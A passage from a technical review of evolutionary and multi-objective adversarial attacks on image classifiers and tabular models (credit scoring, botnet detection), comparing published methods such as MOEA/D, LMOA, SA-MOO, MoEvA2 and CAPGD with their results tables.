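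The objectives include the standard deviation because a low mean can hide an angle at which the attack fails. Suppose one perturbation leaves the model's confidence in the correct class at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.9 over five angles, and another leaves it at 0.2 every time. The first has the lower mean, 0.18, but the model is right at the fifth angle. The standard deviations are 0.36 and 0. A tester could instead use one objective and minimise the highest confidence over all the angles, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

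### The MOEA/D algorithm

To solve these problems, Suzuki and colleagues used MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm that Zhang and Li published in 2007. It splits a multi-objective problem into many single-objective subproblems, each with its own weights, and solves them together. Their subproblems use the Tchebycheff score, which is the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point z across the objectives.

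1. Choose a set of weight vectors, one for each subproblem. For each subproblem, list the ten with the most similar weights as its neighbours.
2. Give every subproblem one candidate, and set z to the best value found so far on each objective.
3. Pick about a fifth of the subproblems to work on in this generation.
4. For each of these, take its candidate a and draw two others, b and c. With probability 0.8 they come from the neighbours, and otherwise from the whole population. Form a new candidate by replacing some of a's values with a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed number, and then mutate it. This way of recombining candidates is called differential evolution.
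5. Run the model on the new candidate, and update z if the candidate improves on it.
6. Compare the new candidate with the current ones in the group that b and c came from, in random order, and let it replace the first one it beats.
7. Repeat from step 3 for a set number of generations.

For example, suppose the two objectives are size and remaining confidence, z = (0, 0), and the new candidate is (0.6, 0.6). A subproblem with equal weights holds (0.7, 0.8), which scores 0.4. The new candidate has a lower score, 0.3, and replaces it. Another subproblem, with a weight of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on confidence, holds (0.1, 0.95). This solution scores 0.19 and the new candidate scores 0.48, so the existing solution stays. The method draws on neighbours because subproblems with similar weights tend to have similar solutions. The limit of one replacement stops a single good candidate from taking over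 the population.

If there are constraints, step 6 applies NSGA-II's constraint rule before it compares scores.

### One photograph of a frog

The first experiment used problem 2 on a single CIFAR-10 photograph. The target was a small convolutional network with no defence, which was 99.28% confident that the picture showed a frog. The photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so every candidate was a list of 3,072 numbers. Suzuki and colleagues ran a population of 500 for 1,000 generations and required the network's confidence in "frog" to fall below 20%.

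Solutions on the resulting front changed from 15 to over 400 of the 1,024 pixels. Some of this spread may come from the starting population, which was divided into eight groups. The sparsest group could change at most 0.5% of the pixels, by large amounts, and the densest could change up to 95%, by small amounts. It's unclear how much of the front the search would have found from an ordinary random start.

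The solutions are also less varied than one would expect from the pixel counts. The paper shows three of them, all of which the network classified as a deer, with confidence between 41.8% and 50.3%. Two of the three had similar patterns of changed pixels. The solutions may exploit the same weakness.

In the second experiment, on problem 3, the search ran for 2,000 generations with rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. The table shows one solution from the front.

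| Rotation | Original: confidence in "frog" | Altered: confidence in "frog" | Altered: network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 26.8% | 1.0% | cat |
| −45° | 20.9% | 1.2% | cat |
| −30° | 98.9% | 0.9% | truck |
| −15° | 90.6% | 1.8% | bird |
| 0° | 99.3% | 3.6% | deer |
| 15° | 99.5% | 5.9% | truck |
| 30° | 94.6% | 2.7% | truck |
| 45° | 77.0% | 1.1% | cat |
| 60° | 70.5% | 3.2% | cat |

Confidence in "frog" never rose above 5.9%. At −45° and −60° the network already misclassified the original as a cat, so the attack caused new errors at seven of the nine angles. This is a stronger result than the first, because an attack designed only for the upright image might well fail on a tilted one. But Suzuki and colleagues didn't run the search without the standard deviation as an objective, so its contribution is unknown.

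The search took many evaluations for a single photograph. The paper gives no query count, but 500 candidates over 2,000 generations would be a million evaluations if every subproblem got a new candidate in every generation. MOEA/D works on about a fifth of the subproblems per generation, so the number was probably nearer 200,000, and each evaluation covers several angles.

### Larger photographs

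An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which is a lot of variables for an evolutionary search. Suzuki and colleagues reduced the number either by changing the brightness of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, which left 5,625 variables, or by changing the image's frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which left between 848 and 1,424. They tried both methods on VGG16, a widely used classifier, with a photograph of a tabby cat, and then used the frequency method on five more photographs. VGG16 classified an altered photograph of an airliner as an aircraft carrier with 94.9% confidence, and one of an electric guitar as an eft, a kind of newt, with only 19.7%.

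The paper uses seven photographs in total. Suzuki and colleagues don't compare their attack's strength with that of any other attack, and they say they can't guarantee better adversarial examples than earlier methods.

Two years later, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) compared the earlier attack with their own, LMOA, on 30 ImageNet photographs in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*. The earlier attack cut the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-101 from 100% to 6.67% and that of Inception-v3 from 86.67% to 16.67%, but it left visible noise over the whole picture. LMOA cut both to 0% with changes that were less visible.

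LMOA first uses a separate small model to produce an attention map, which marks the regions that matter most for the classification. The search may change only pixels in those regions. Each candidate consists of a list of which values change and a list of how much each one changes. Two small neural networks learn compressed versions of these lists from the best candidates so far, and LMOA does much of the recombination in the compressed form. The objectives are confidence in the correct class and the ℓ2 size of the change. With 50 candidates and 200 generations, the attack makes 10,000 queries per image.

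ResNet-101 was tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Boundary Attack starts from a different picture and moves it towards the original, while ZOO estimates gradients from queries.

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy under attack | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 77.1% | – |
| Boundary Attack | 125,000 | 30% | 0.036 |
| ZOO | 264,170 | 10% | 4.82 |
| LMOA | 10,000 | 0% | 3.96 |

LMOA beats ZOO on all three measures. The comparison with Boundary Attack is less clear, because that attack's changes were about 110 times smaller. Both of these older attacks date from 2017, and the test doesn't include Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack.

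Wang, Yin and colleagues also tried NSGA-II on the same problem, using two photographs. It fooled the classifiers, but only with large changes, so its front was accurate at one end and wrong at the other. A tester who had only that front would have concluded that these models fail only under large perturbations.

### Photo filters instead of pixel changes

The filter attack by Baia and colleagues avoids the problem of many variables. It combines five filters and tunes only two settings for each, the intensity of the effect and how far to blend the filtered picture with the original. Baia and colleagues evolved one sequence of filters on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs and applied it to 9,800 others. The best version fooled the model on 63.8% of them, and the Feature Squeezing detector caught 3.4% of the successful ones. In earlier tests, the same detector had caught 84.5% of examples from eleven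 other attacks. Tuning the settings by random changes instead of evolution gave a success rate of 56.3%, with 4.5% detected.

These low figures may be due to the filters themselves rather than the second objective, the detection rate. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colours and smooths the picture, which removes scattered noise. A filter changes the whole picture evenly, so it might get past the detector even if the search ignored detection. A run with success as the only objective would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one. It also gives no query count, though a finished sequence needs no more queries for each new picture. *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Baia, Milani and Poggioni, 2021), published the same year, added a measure of image quality to the search.

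### A sparse attack with a different dominance rule

An attack that limits the number of changed pixels often doesn't limit how much each one changes, which leaves obvious bright dots. In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li (2023) aimed to reduce both the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) and the size of the change (ℓ2). Their attack, SA-MOO, may alter up to 24 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image or 150 in an ImageNet image. It either leaves each colour value in those pixels unchanged or moves it as far up or down as possible. Leaving more values unchanged reduces ℓ2 and eventually ℓ0, so the search needs only two objectives, the loss and ℓ2.

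Williams and Li replaced ordinary dominance with their own rule:

- a candidate that fools the model dominates one that doesn't;
- if both fool it, the one with the smaller ℓ2 size dominates;
- if neither does, the one with the lower loss dominates.

This rule ranks any two candidates unless they tie, so no front of trade-offs remains. It is the constraint rule of Deb and colleagues, with misclassification as the constraint and size as the only objective. Despite the paper's title, SA-MOO is therefore a minimal-perturbation attack.

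Their main baseline was the attack from *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random search that keeps the number of changed pixels within a fixed limit. They adapted it to use the new rule too. The table gives results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 queries per attack, against a network that had been through adversarial training. (The paper's caption swaps the targeted and untargeted results, judging by its own discussion of them.)

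| Search | Untargeted success | Pixels | ℓ2 | Targeted success | Pixels | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 84.4% | 15.0 | 8.0 | 44.2% | 18.4 | 11.9 |
| SA-MOO with ordinary dominance | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.1 | 8.6% | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Adapted Sparse-RS | 83.5% | 21.1 | 14.3 | 44.2% | 21.2 | 14.4 |

Ordinary dominance did almost as well on untargeted attacks but far worse on targeted ones. A likely reason is that SA-MOO keeps only two candidates. Under ordinary dominance, a candidate with a very small change can survive indefinitely without fooling the model, taking up half the population. The comparison is therefore a poor test of Pareto search, which needs a population large enough to hold a front.

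With 5,000 queries on ImageNet, SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% to 99.2% of images across four models that had no added black-box defence, and the adapted Sparse-RS succeeded on 96.9% to 97.7%. Because both used the new rule, the difference between them doesn't show what the size objective added.

Researchers have since settled on testing this kind of robustness with a fixed limit on how many pixels can change. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the current standard is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two gradient attacks with Sparse-RS. Each changed pixel may take any value, so the test does not penalize the bright dots that Williams and Li objected to.

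### One objective against two

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024), at Delft University of Technology, make the most direct comparison in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*. Their five attacks all vary candidates by adding, removing or recolouring pixels. One attack has a single objective, which is to narrow the gap between the model's two highest confidence scores until the model's answer changes, and then to raise confidence in the wrong answer. The other four also minimise the number of changed pixels, and each selects candidates with a different algorithm (NSGA-II, its successor NSGA-III, MOEA/D or AGE-MOEA).

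Bartlett and colleagues ran each attack ten times on 150 ImageNet photographs and five models, for a total of 37,500 runs. Each run used 20 candidates per generation for at most 600 generations, or about 12,000 queries, and stopped 20 generations after its first success.

The single-objective attack succeeded most often, by a statistically significant margin, although its median success rate of 100% matched MOEA/D's. NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels, and MOEA/D changed by far the most. The single-objective attack changed the second fewest, ahead of three attacks designed to minimise that number. The choice of search algorithm therefore mattered more than the number of objectives.

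They then applied a simple clean-up to the results. It picks a changed pixel, moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%, and stops before the model's answer becomes correct again. For one photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel, it had this effect:

| Search | Changed pixels before | Changed pixels after | Clean-up rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objective | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 47 |
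| NSGA-III | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA | 48 | 9 | 102 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

This is one photograph, but the clean-up also reduced the changes for all five attacks in the wider test. A tester who only wants a small perturbation may do nearly as well with a single-objective search followed by a clean-up as with NSGA-II.

Bartlett and colleagues kept only the successful solution with the fewest changed pixels from each front, and Wang, Yin and colleagues kept the one with the smallest ℓ1 size. Neither group checked whether the discarded solutions exposed different weaknesses, although revealing such differences is supposed to be the main benefit of a front.

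### Universal perturbations

Several recent evolutionary attacks optimise a single number. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) searches the inputs of an image generator this way and reports success rates of up to 75% on object images. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds the ℓ2 size of the perturbation to the loss. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* instead avoids weighted sums because the weights often need careful tuning.

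*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in theory. A universal perturbation is a single change δ that makes a model fail on many images. The two-objective form maximises the misclassification rate Γ and minimises the mean squared change to the pixels ξ, while the constrained form maximises Γ subject to ξ ≤ ε.

They prefer the constrained form because it excludes large perturbations from the search, which can make it faster. They also cite an argument from Gupta, Khosravy and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)*, that there is little point in shrinking a perturbation that is already below the limit of visibility. That is a good argument if the tester knows where the limit is. The experimental support is weak, though. The 2026 paper cites the 2024 results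 as favouring the constrained form in one place and the two-objective form in another, and its own experiments use only a single objective:

fitness = Γ − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

When size is below the limit ε, it doesn't affect the score. Above ε, the score is a weighted sum of success and size, with weight λ on size. The limit shrinks from 85 to 35 during the run.

The search used 50 candidates, 64 generations and batches of 64 images. The paper gives no query count, but these settings imply about 205,000 classifications, all on one model, GoogLeNet. Applying the finished perturbation requires no further queries.

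| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 59% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 28% |

The 2024 attack cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a typical change of about 20 brightness steps out of 255, compared with about 7 steps for the new attack.

Most of this improvement came from making the perturbation smaller. In the example that Wang, Khosravy and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification rate on a batch rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last, while the norm of the perturbation fell from about 110 to about 40. Large random noise already caused most of the misclassifications, and the search mainly removed the noise that wasn't needed.

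At first, the search carried the best candidate from each generation into the next, and a large random perturbation from the first generation stayed on top for the whole run. Discarding all parents after each generation solved this. A Pareto search might also have avoided the problem, because under Pareto dominance, smaller perturbations with slightly lower success would have survived alongside the large one.

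## Credit scoring and botnet detection: attacks that must obey the rules of the data

Nearly any grid of pixels is a valid picture, so an attack on an image classifier has to respect little more than a limit on the size of the change. The fields of a loan application, however, depend on one another, and most random changes to them produce an application that no lender could receive. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack for this kind of data that treats rule-breaking as a separate objective, alongside the model's score and the size of the change. Against two neural networks, the attack succeeded on nearly every input, while PGD, the standard gradient attack, produced nothing usable. A better gradient attack has since closed much of that gap.

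### The data and their rules

The paper uses four tabular datasets, with one row per case and one column per feature. The credit data describe loans that Lending Club, an online lender, had granted. Borrowers failed to repay 20% of them, and a neural network predicts which ones. Its performance is mediocre. Given one loan that failed and one that was repaid, it ranks the pair correctly about 72% of the time. The botnet data describe traffic on a university campus, where hijacked computers produced about 0.7% of the records. The botnet network ranks more than 99% of pairs correctly.

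| Data | Features | Features the attacker can't change | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (LCLD) | 47 | 19 | 10 |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 756 | 324 | 360 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 88 | 7 |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 63 | not stated | 14 |

In the credit data, the fixed features are those that Lending Club controls. In the botnet data, one rule limits packets to 1,500 bytes, and another stops the attacker from reducing the number of connections. Each attack starts from rows in the class an attacker would want to leave, such as 4,000 failed loans or 389 botnet records, and tries to move them into the other class.

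An attacker could instead alter the real object, for example by rewriting a piece of malware and checking that it still runs. That guarantees a feasible result, but it takes more computation, and each domain needs its own tools. Simonetto and colleagues change only the features and ask the tester to write down the rules the data must obey.

### From a rule to a penalty

Testers write the rules in a small language. A rule compares two expressions, limits a feature to a list of values, or joins two other rules with "and" or "or". An expression is a constant, a feature, a feature's original value, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷. Because an expression can refer to the original value, a tester can require that the number of connections not fall below its original value.

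A program then turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when a row obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the row is from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny number |
| a = b | the absolute value of a − b |
| a is one of several listed values | the distance from a to the nearest of them |
| both of two rules | the sum of their penalties |
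| either of two rules | the smaller of their penalties |

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) includes the credit rule that an applicant's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. An application with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2. For phishing, one rule is that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash. In the language this becomes "the count of http is at most 0, or the count of slashes is above 0". An address with one "http" and no slash has a penalty of min(1, τ) = τ, which is tiny even though such an address can't exist. If the tester had written "at least 1" instead of "above 0", the penalty would be 1, so the wording of a rule affects how strongly it guides a search.

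The most instructive rule in the credit data links the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, (1 + R)ᵀ is 1.43077 and the instalment is 332.14. If an attack cuts the loan to 9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the formula gives 315.54, so the penalty is 16.61 (calculated from the unrounded instalments). The attacks work on features scaled from 0 to 1, so the penalty they use is smaller.

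### MoEvA2: three objectives and one population

The multi-objective attack, MoEvA2, looks for altered rows x near an original row x₀. Let h(x) be the model's score for the class that the attacker wants to leave, such as the predicted chance that a loan will fail. The attack minimises three quantities, and a row counts as a success only if it meets all three conditions on the right:

- g₁(x) = h(x), with g₁ < t
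- g₂(x) = ‖x − x₀‖, with g₂ ≤ ε
- g₃(x) = the sum of all the penalties, with g₃ = 0

Here t is the score at which the model's decision changes. The search keeps lowering h(x) instead of stopping at t, so it needs only the model's score and the list of rules, not the value of t.

The search is a version of NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II for three or more objectives. It runs as follows.

1. Fill the population with copies of the original row.
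2. Choose pairs of parents. The paper's main text describes a tournament based on dominance, and its appendix describes a random draw.
3. Cut both parents at the same two places and swap the stretch in between to make the children.
4. Change some of each child's features at random. This step leaves the fixed features alone and keeps every value within its bounds.
5. Add the children to the population and compute the three objectives.
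6. Fill the next population front by front, as NSGA-II does. If the last front doesn't fit, keep the rows that spread the population best over a set of directions in the space of objective values.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of generations, then return the whole population.

Simonetto and colleagues start the search from copies of the original row because that row obeys every rule, which makes it easier to reach other valid rows. In early trials, copies worked better than random rows. A random row would almost never satisfy the instalment formula, while a search that starts from a real application can leave the formula's four fields unchanged and alter others.

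They chose this form of crossover because children keep their parents' values, which helps the children satisfy the rules but doesn't guarantee it. A child that takes a loan of 9,500 from one parent and an instalment of 332.14 from the other has the penalty of 16.61, even if neither parent had a penalty.

### C-PGD: penalties inside the loss

The same paper also adapts PGD. Constrained PGD, or C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss:

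maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Of the penalties, the gradient includes only the convex ones, which have no false minima, and a repair step handles the other rules after each move. This is scalarisation with every weight fixed at 1, so a step that raises the loss by 0.5 and the penalties by 0.3 counts as progress, even though it moves the row further from any application a lender could receive.

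Before settling on this design, Simonetto and colleagues tried running plain PGD and then using a mathematical solver to find the nearest row that obeys the rules. Either the corrected row no longer fooled the model, or the solver found no solution within the size limit.

The table shows the results on the two neural networks as percentages of the original rows. To count in the last column, a single altered row must do both things.

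| Data | Attack | Obeys the rules, within ε | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Credit | PGD + solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Credit | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Credit | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | PGD + solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

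A tester who ignored the rules would have reported that PGD defeats the botnet detector every time, although none of its examples could exist as real traffic.

Random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and have no gradient for an attack to follow. Against them, MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.51% of credit rows, 39.30% of malware, 31.89% of phishing addresses and 5.41% of botnet records. An older attack that ignores the rules succeeded on 8.50% of phishing addresses and none of the rows in the other three datasets. For every piece of malware, MoEvA2 found a row that obeyed the rules and a row that fooled the forest, but it found a single row that did both for only 39.30%.

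### Why 360 penalties defeat the gradient

Adding the penalties to PGD on the botnet data cut the share of records that fooled the network from 100% to 17.57%, and still no record obeyed the rules. Simonetto and colleagues explain that each of the 360 rules adds a term to the function, and the gradients of these terms point in different or even opposite directions.

Suppose that raising one feature by a unit adds 2 to the loss and adds 1 to the penalty for each of four broken rules. The net effect is −2, so the attack lowers the feature and moves away from an error. If raising the feature instead increases the penalty for two of the rules and reduces it equally for the other two, the changes cancel out, and the attack raises the feature as if there were no rules.

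Another difficulty is that each penalty stays at zero, and so has no effect, until a step breaks its rule. The original row satisfies all the rules, so the first step of C-PGD is the same as that of plain PGD. That step can break many rules at once, and later steps that fix some of them may break others. The attack succeeds only if all 360 penalties are zero at the same time.

MoEvA2 doesn't have to combine these directions. It can keep a row that lowers the model's score slightly and breaks no rules alongside one that lowers it a lot and breaks fifty. But the search needed many generations on the botnet data, where it succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. On the credit data, it reached 95.45% after only 50. A tester who ran both searches for 100 generations would have concluded that the botnet detector was mostly robust. More steps hardly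 helped C-PGD, whose success rate on the credit data rose from 8.88% with 500 steps to 10.75% with 2,000.

### Retraining, and adding rules on purpose

Simonetto and colleagues then retrained the models on examples from their own attacks, limiting the changes in these examples to a quarter of the size allowed in the later attacks. On the credit network, retraining on MoEvA2's examples cut C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to 2.70% and MoEvA2's from 97.48% to 85.20%. Retraining on the same number of C-PGD examples left MoEvA2's success rate at 94.90%. On the botnet network, retraining cut MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0.8%.

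Their other defence adds features solely to create new rules. For a pair of important features, the new feature records whether exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and the rule requires this record to be correct. An attack that moves one of the pair across its average must therefore change the new feature too, and the function that computes it has no useful gradient. This defence cut MoEvA2's success rate to 80.43% on the credit network and to 0% on the botnet network. Combining it with retraining on a larger set of examples cut the credit figure to about 77%, compared with 82% for that retraining alone.

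MoEvA2's success rates on the random forests were as follows.

| Data | No defence | Retraining | Added rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Phishing | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

The added rules may protect the model less than these figures indicate. In a working system, the lender's software would compute the new feature from the application, so an applicant who changed the other two fields would get the correct value automatically. The rule hinders only a search that changes features separately. Some of the gain could still be real, because training on the new features also changes the model. To find out how much, a tester would need to repeat the attack with the new features recalculated after every change.

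### One valid row counts as a success

These experiments support the use of rules much more clearly than the use of a Pareto front. MoEvA2 returns a population for each original row, but the attack on that row counts as a success if any member meets the three conditions. Once the distance is below ε, reducing it further doesn't improve the success rate. For retraining, Simonetto and colleagues keep only the row on which the model is most confidently wrong. They don't report which features the successful attacks changed, so the 97.48% on the credit network could reflect many weaknesses or just one.

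Nor does the comparison with C-PGD isolate the effect of separate objectives, because the two attacks differ in two ways. One follows a gradient and adds its goals together, and the other evolves a population and keeps them apart. A fairer rival would be an evolutionary search on a weighted sum. *PermuteAttack* (2020) has one for credit scorecards, with the fitness

‖f(x)ₜ − f(x₀)ₜ‖₂ − ρ₀‖x₀ − x‖₀ − ρ₁‖x₀ − x‖₂

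where f(x)ₜ is the model's output for the target class, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are weights. This fitness has no term for broken rules, but a tester could add g₃ with a third weight. Simonetto and colleagues say that their separate objectives save the tester from tuning such weights. That is a practical advantage, but they didn't test whether it also leads to more successful attacks.

### A better gradient step

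Three years later, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, returned to the gradient method. They suspected that C-PGD failed because it shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, didn't react when progress stalled, could get stuck among invalid rows, and always started from the original. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- it halves the step size when progress stalls, as Auto-PGD does;
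- it carries part of each step over into the next, a technique known as momentum;
- after every step, it recalculates any feature that a rule defines by an equation;
- it runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the size limit.

If a step cuts the loan in the earlier example to 9,500, the repair sets the instalment to 315.54 and the penalty is zero. On the credit data, the repair made CAPGD much stronger against one network, lowering the network's robust accuracy from 30.4% to 6.3%. It made almost no difference on the phishing data or on a set of intensive-care records.

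The complete attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD fails. The table gives the robust accuracy of five published network designs, where lower figures mean a stronger attack, and the times in seconds.

| Data | Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Time, CAPGD | Time, MoEvA2 | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
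| Credit | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5 | 124 | 83 |
| Credit | RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Credit | VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 | 49 | 13 |
| Credit | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 3 | 60 | 57 |
| Credit | TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4 | 68 | 23 |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 4 | 98 | 110 |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 9 | 98 | 112 |
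| Botnet | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4 | 107 | 116 |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 5 | 105 | 119 |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7 | 157 | 182 |

On the credit, phishing and intensive-care data together, CAPGD did more damage than MoEvA2 in 10 of 15 cases. It took between 1 and 8 seconds, and MoEvA2 took between 48 and 165. Much of MoEvA2's lead in 2021 therefore came from the weakness of C-PGD. (In the 2024 tests, C-PGD had no effect at all on the credit networks, but it ran for only 10 steps there, compared with 1,000 in the earlier paper.)

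The botnet data are the exception, because every gradient attack failed on all five networks, while MoEvA2 broke one completely and another in part. Across all the data, CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows that the search attacks missed, and MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 that the others missed. The attacks in AutoAttack complement each other in the same way.

Some of the high figures in the table are due to a short search. Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 for 100 generations. When they ran it for 200, the robust accuracy of RLN on botnet traffic fell from 94.0% to below 40%, and with 1,000 generations it reached zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even at 1,000 generations.

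Raising the size limit ε from 1 to 5 on the credit data increased STG's measured robust accuracy from 38.5% to 48.9%. A limit of 5 allows every change that a limit of 1 allows, so this is a case of hardness inversion, and the search at the larger limit must have missed failures.

Adversarial training with PGD made some of the credit networks much more robust. Against CAA, TabTransformer's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%. VIME's reached only 10.4%, and TabNet's fell to zero even without an attack. These accuracies cover only rows in the class the attacker wants to leave, so a model that rejected every applicant would score 100%.

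### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of synthetic tables before it receives any real data. For a new task, it takes labelled past cases, called the context, together with the rows to classify, and needs no further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the credit, phishing and intensive-care data, with contexts of up to 10,000 rows. They could not use the botnet data, on which the gradient attacks had failed, because the models accept at most 500 features.

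The table compares them with STG and two models based on decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. Each cell gives robust accuracy with no attack, then under CAPGD, then under CAA. CAPGD can't run on the tree-based models.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0% | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2% | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2% | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2% | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5% |
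| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3% | 97.4 / – / 16.3% | 80.4 / – / 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5% | 95.9 / – / 48.3% | 49.3 / – / 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6% | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9% | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6% |

The strongest evidence for the multi-objective search comes from TabICL on phishing addresses, where the gradient attack alone left robust accuracy at 82.9% and the search then lowered it to 20.2%. A full attack on a foundation model took about an hour on a graphics processor, and MoEvA2 accounted for more than 90% of the work. Even so, the search may have been too short, because on phishing addresses the robust accuracy of both models more than halved when the search went from 50 to 200 generations.

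Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces rows of the context with attacked versions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With the gradient attack CAPGD, this took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on the credit data and more than five and a half on the intensive-care data. On phishing addresses, the defended model had a robust accuracy of 94.7% against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, almost the same as with no defence. A developer who tested it only with CAPGD would have missed this weakness. When the context contained examples from CAA instead, robust accuracy against CAA rose to 69.4%. On the credit data it rose from 9.0% to 41.2%, compared with 14.7% for the CAPGD version. The evaluation somewhat favours the CAA version because it uses the same attack for the defence and the test.

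MoEvA2 also misses some attacks that would succeed. On the random forest for credit scoring, CAA consists of MoEvA2 alone, and it reduced robust accuracy to 27.5%. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on examples that CAA had built against VIME, a neural network, robust accuracy was only 6.5%. MoEvA2 had therefore missed feasible changes that fool the forest on about a fifth of the rows. The 2021 success rates on random forests may be too low for the same reason.

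### Tests that leave out the rules

Many tests on tabular data still ignore some of the data's rules. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 53 studies. Of these, 33 accounted for features that the attacker can't change, and 28 accounted for relations between features. Only 13 accounted for both as well as limits on the type and range of each value.

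Testing only with attacks that ignore the data's rules can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) evaluated more than 200 models on five data sets. Among models with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. Adversarial training on augmented data produced a clear relation for only three of the five network designs.

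Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on detecting network intrusions. They used a simplified attack modelled on CAPGD that may change every feature and enforces no rules about how they relate. Unlike the earlier papers, they also tested random noise of the same size as a control. On one data set, the attack fooled TabICL 35.1 percentage points more often than noise did at ε = 0.05, but only 0.6 points more often at ε = 0.5, where noise alone was almost as effective. Nassiri and colleagues say their results show a weakness in the model, not that anyone could produce the altered traffic, and they call for a comparison with the full CAPGD and CAA.

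## Adversarial hypervolume: scoring a model over all perturbation sizes

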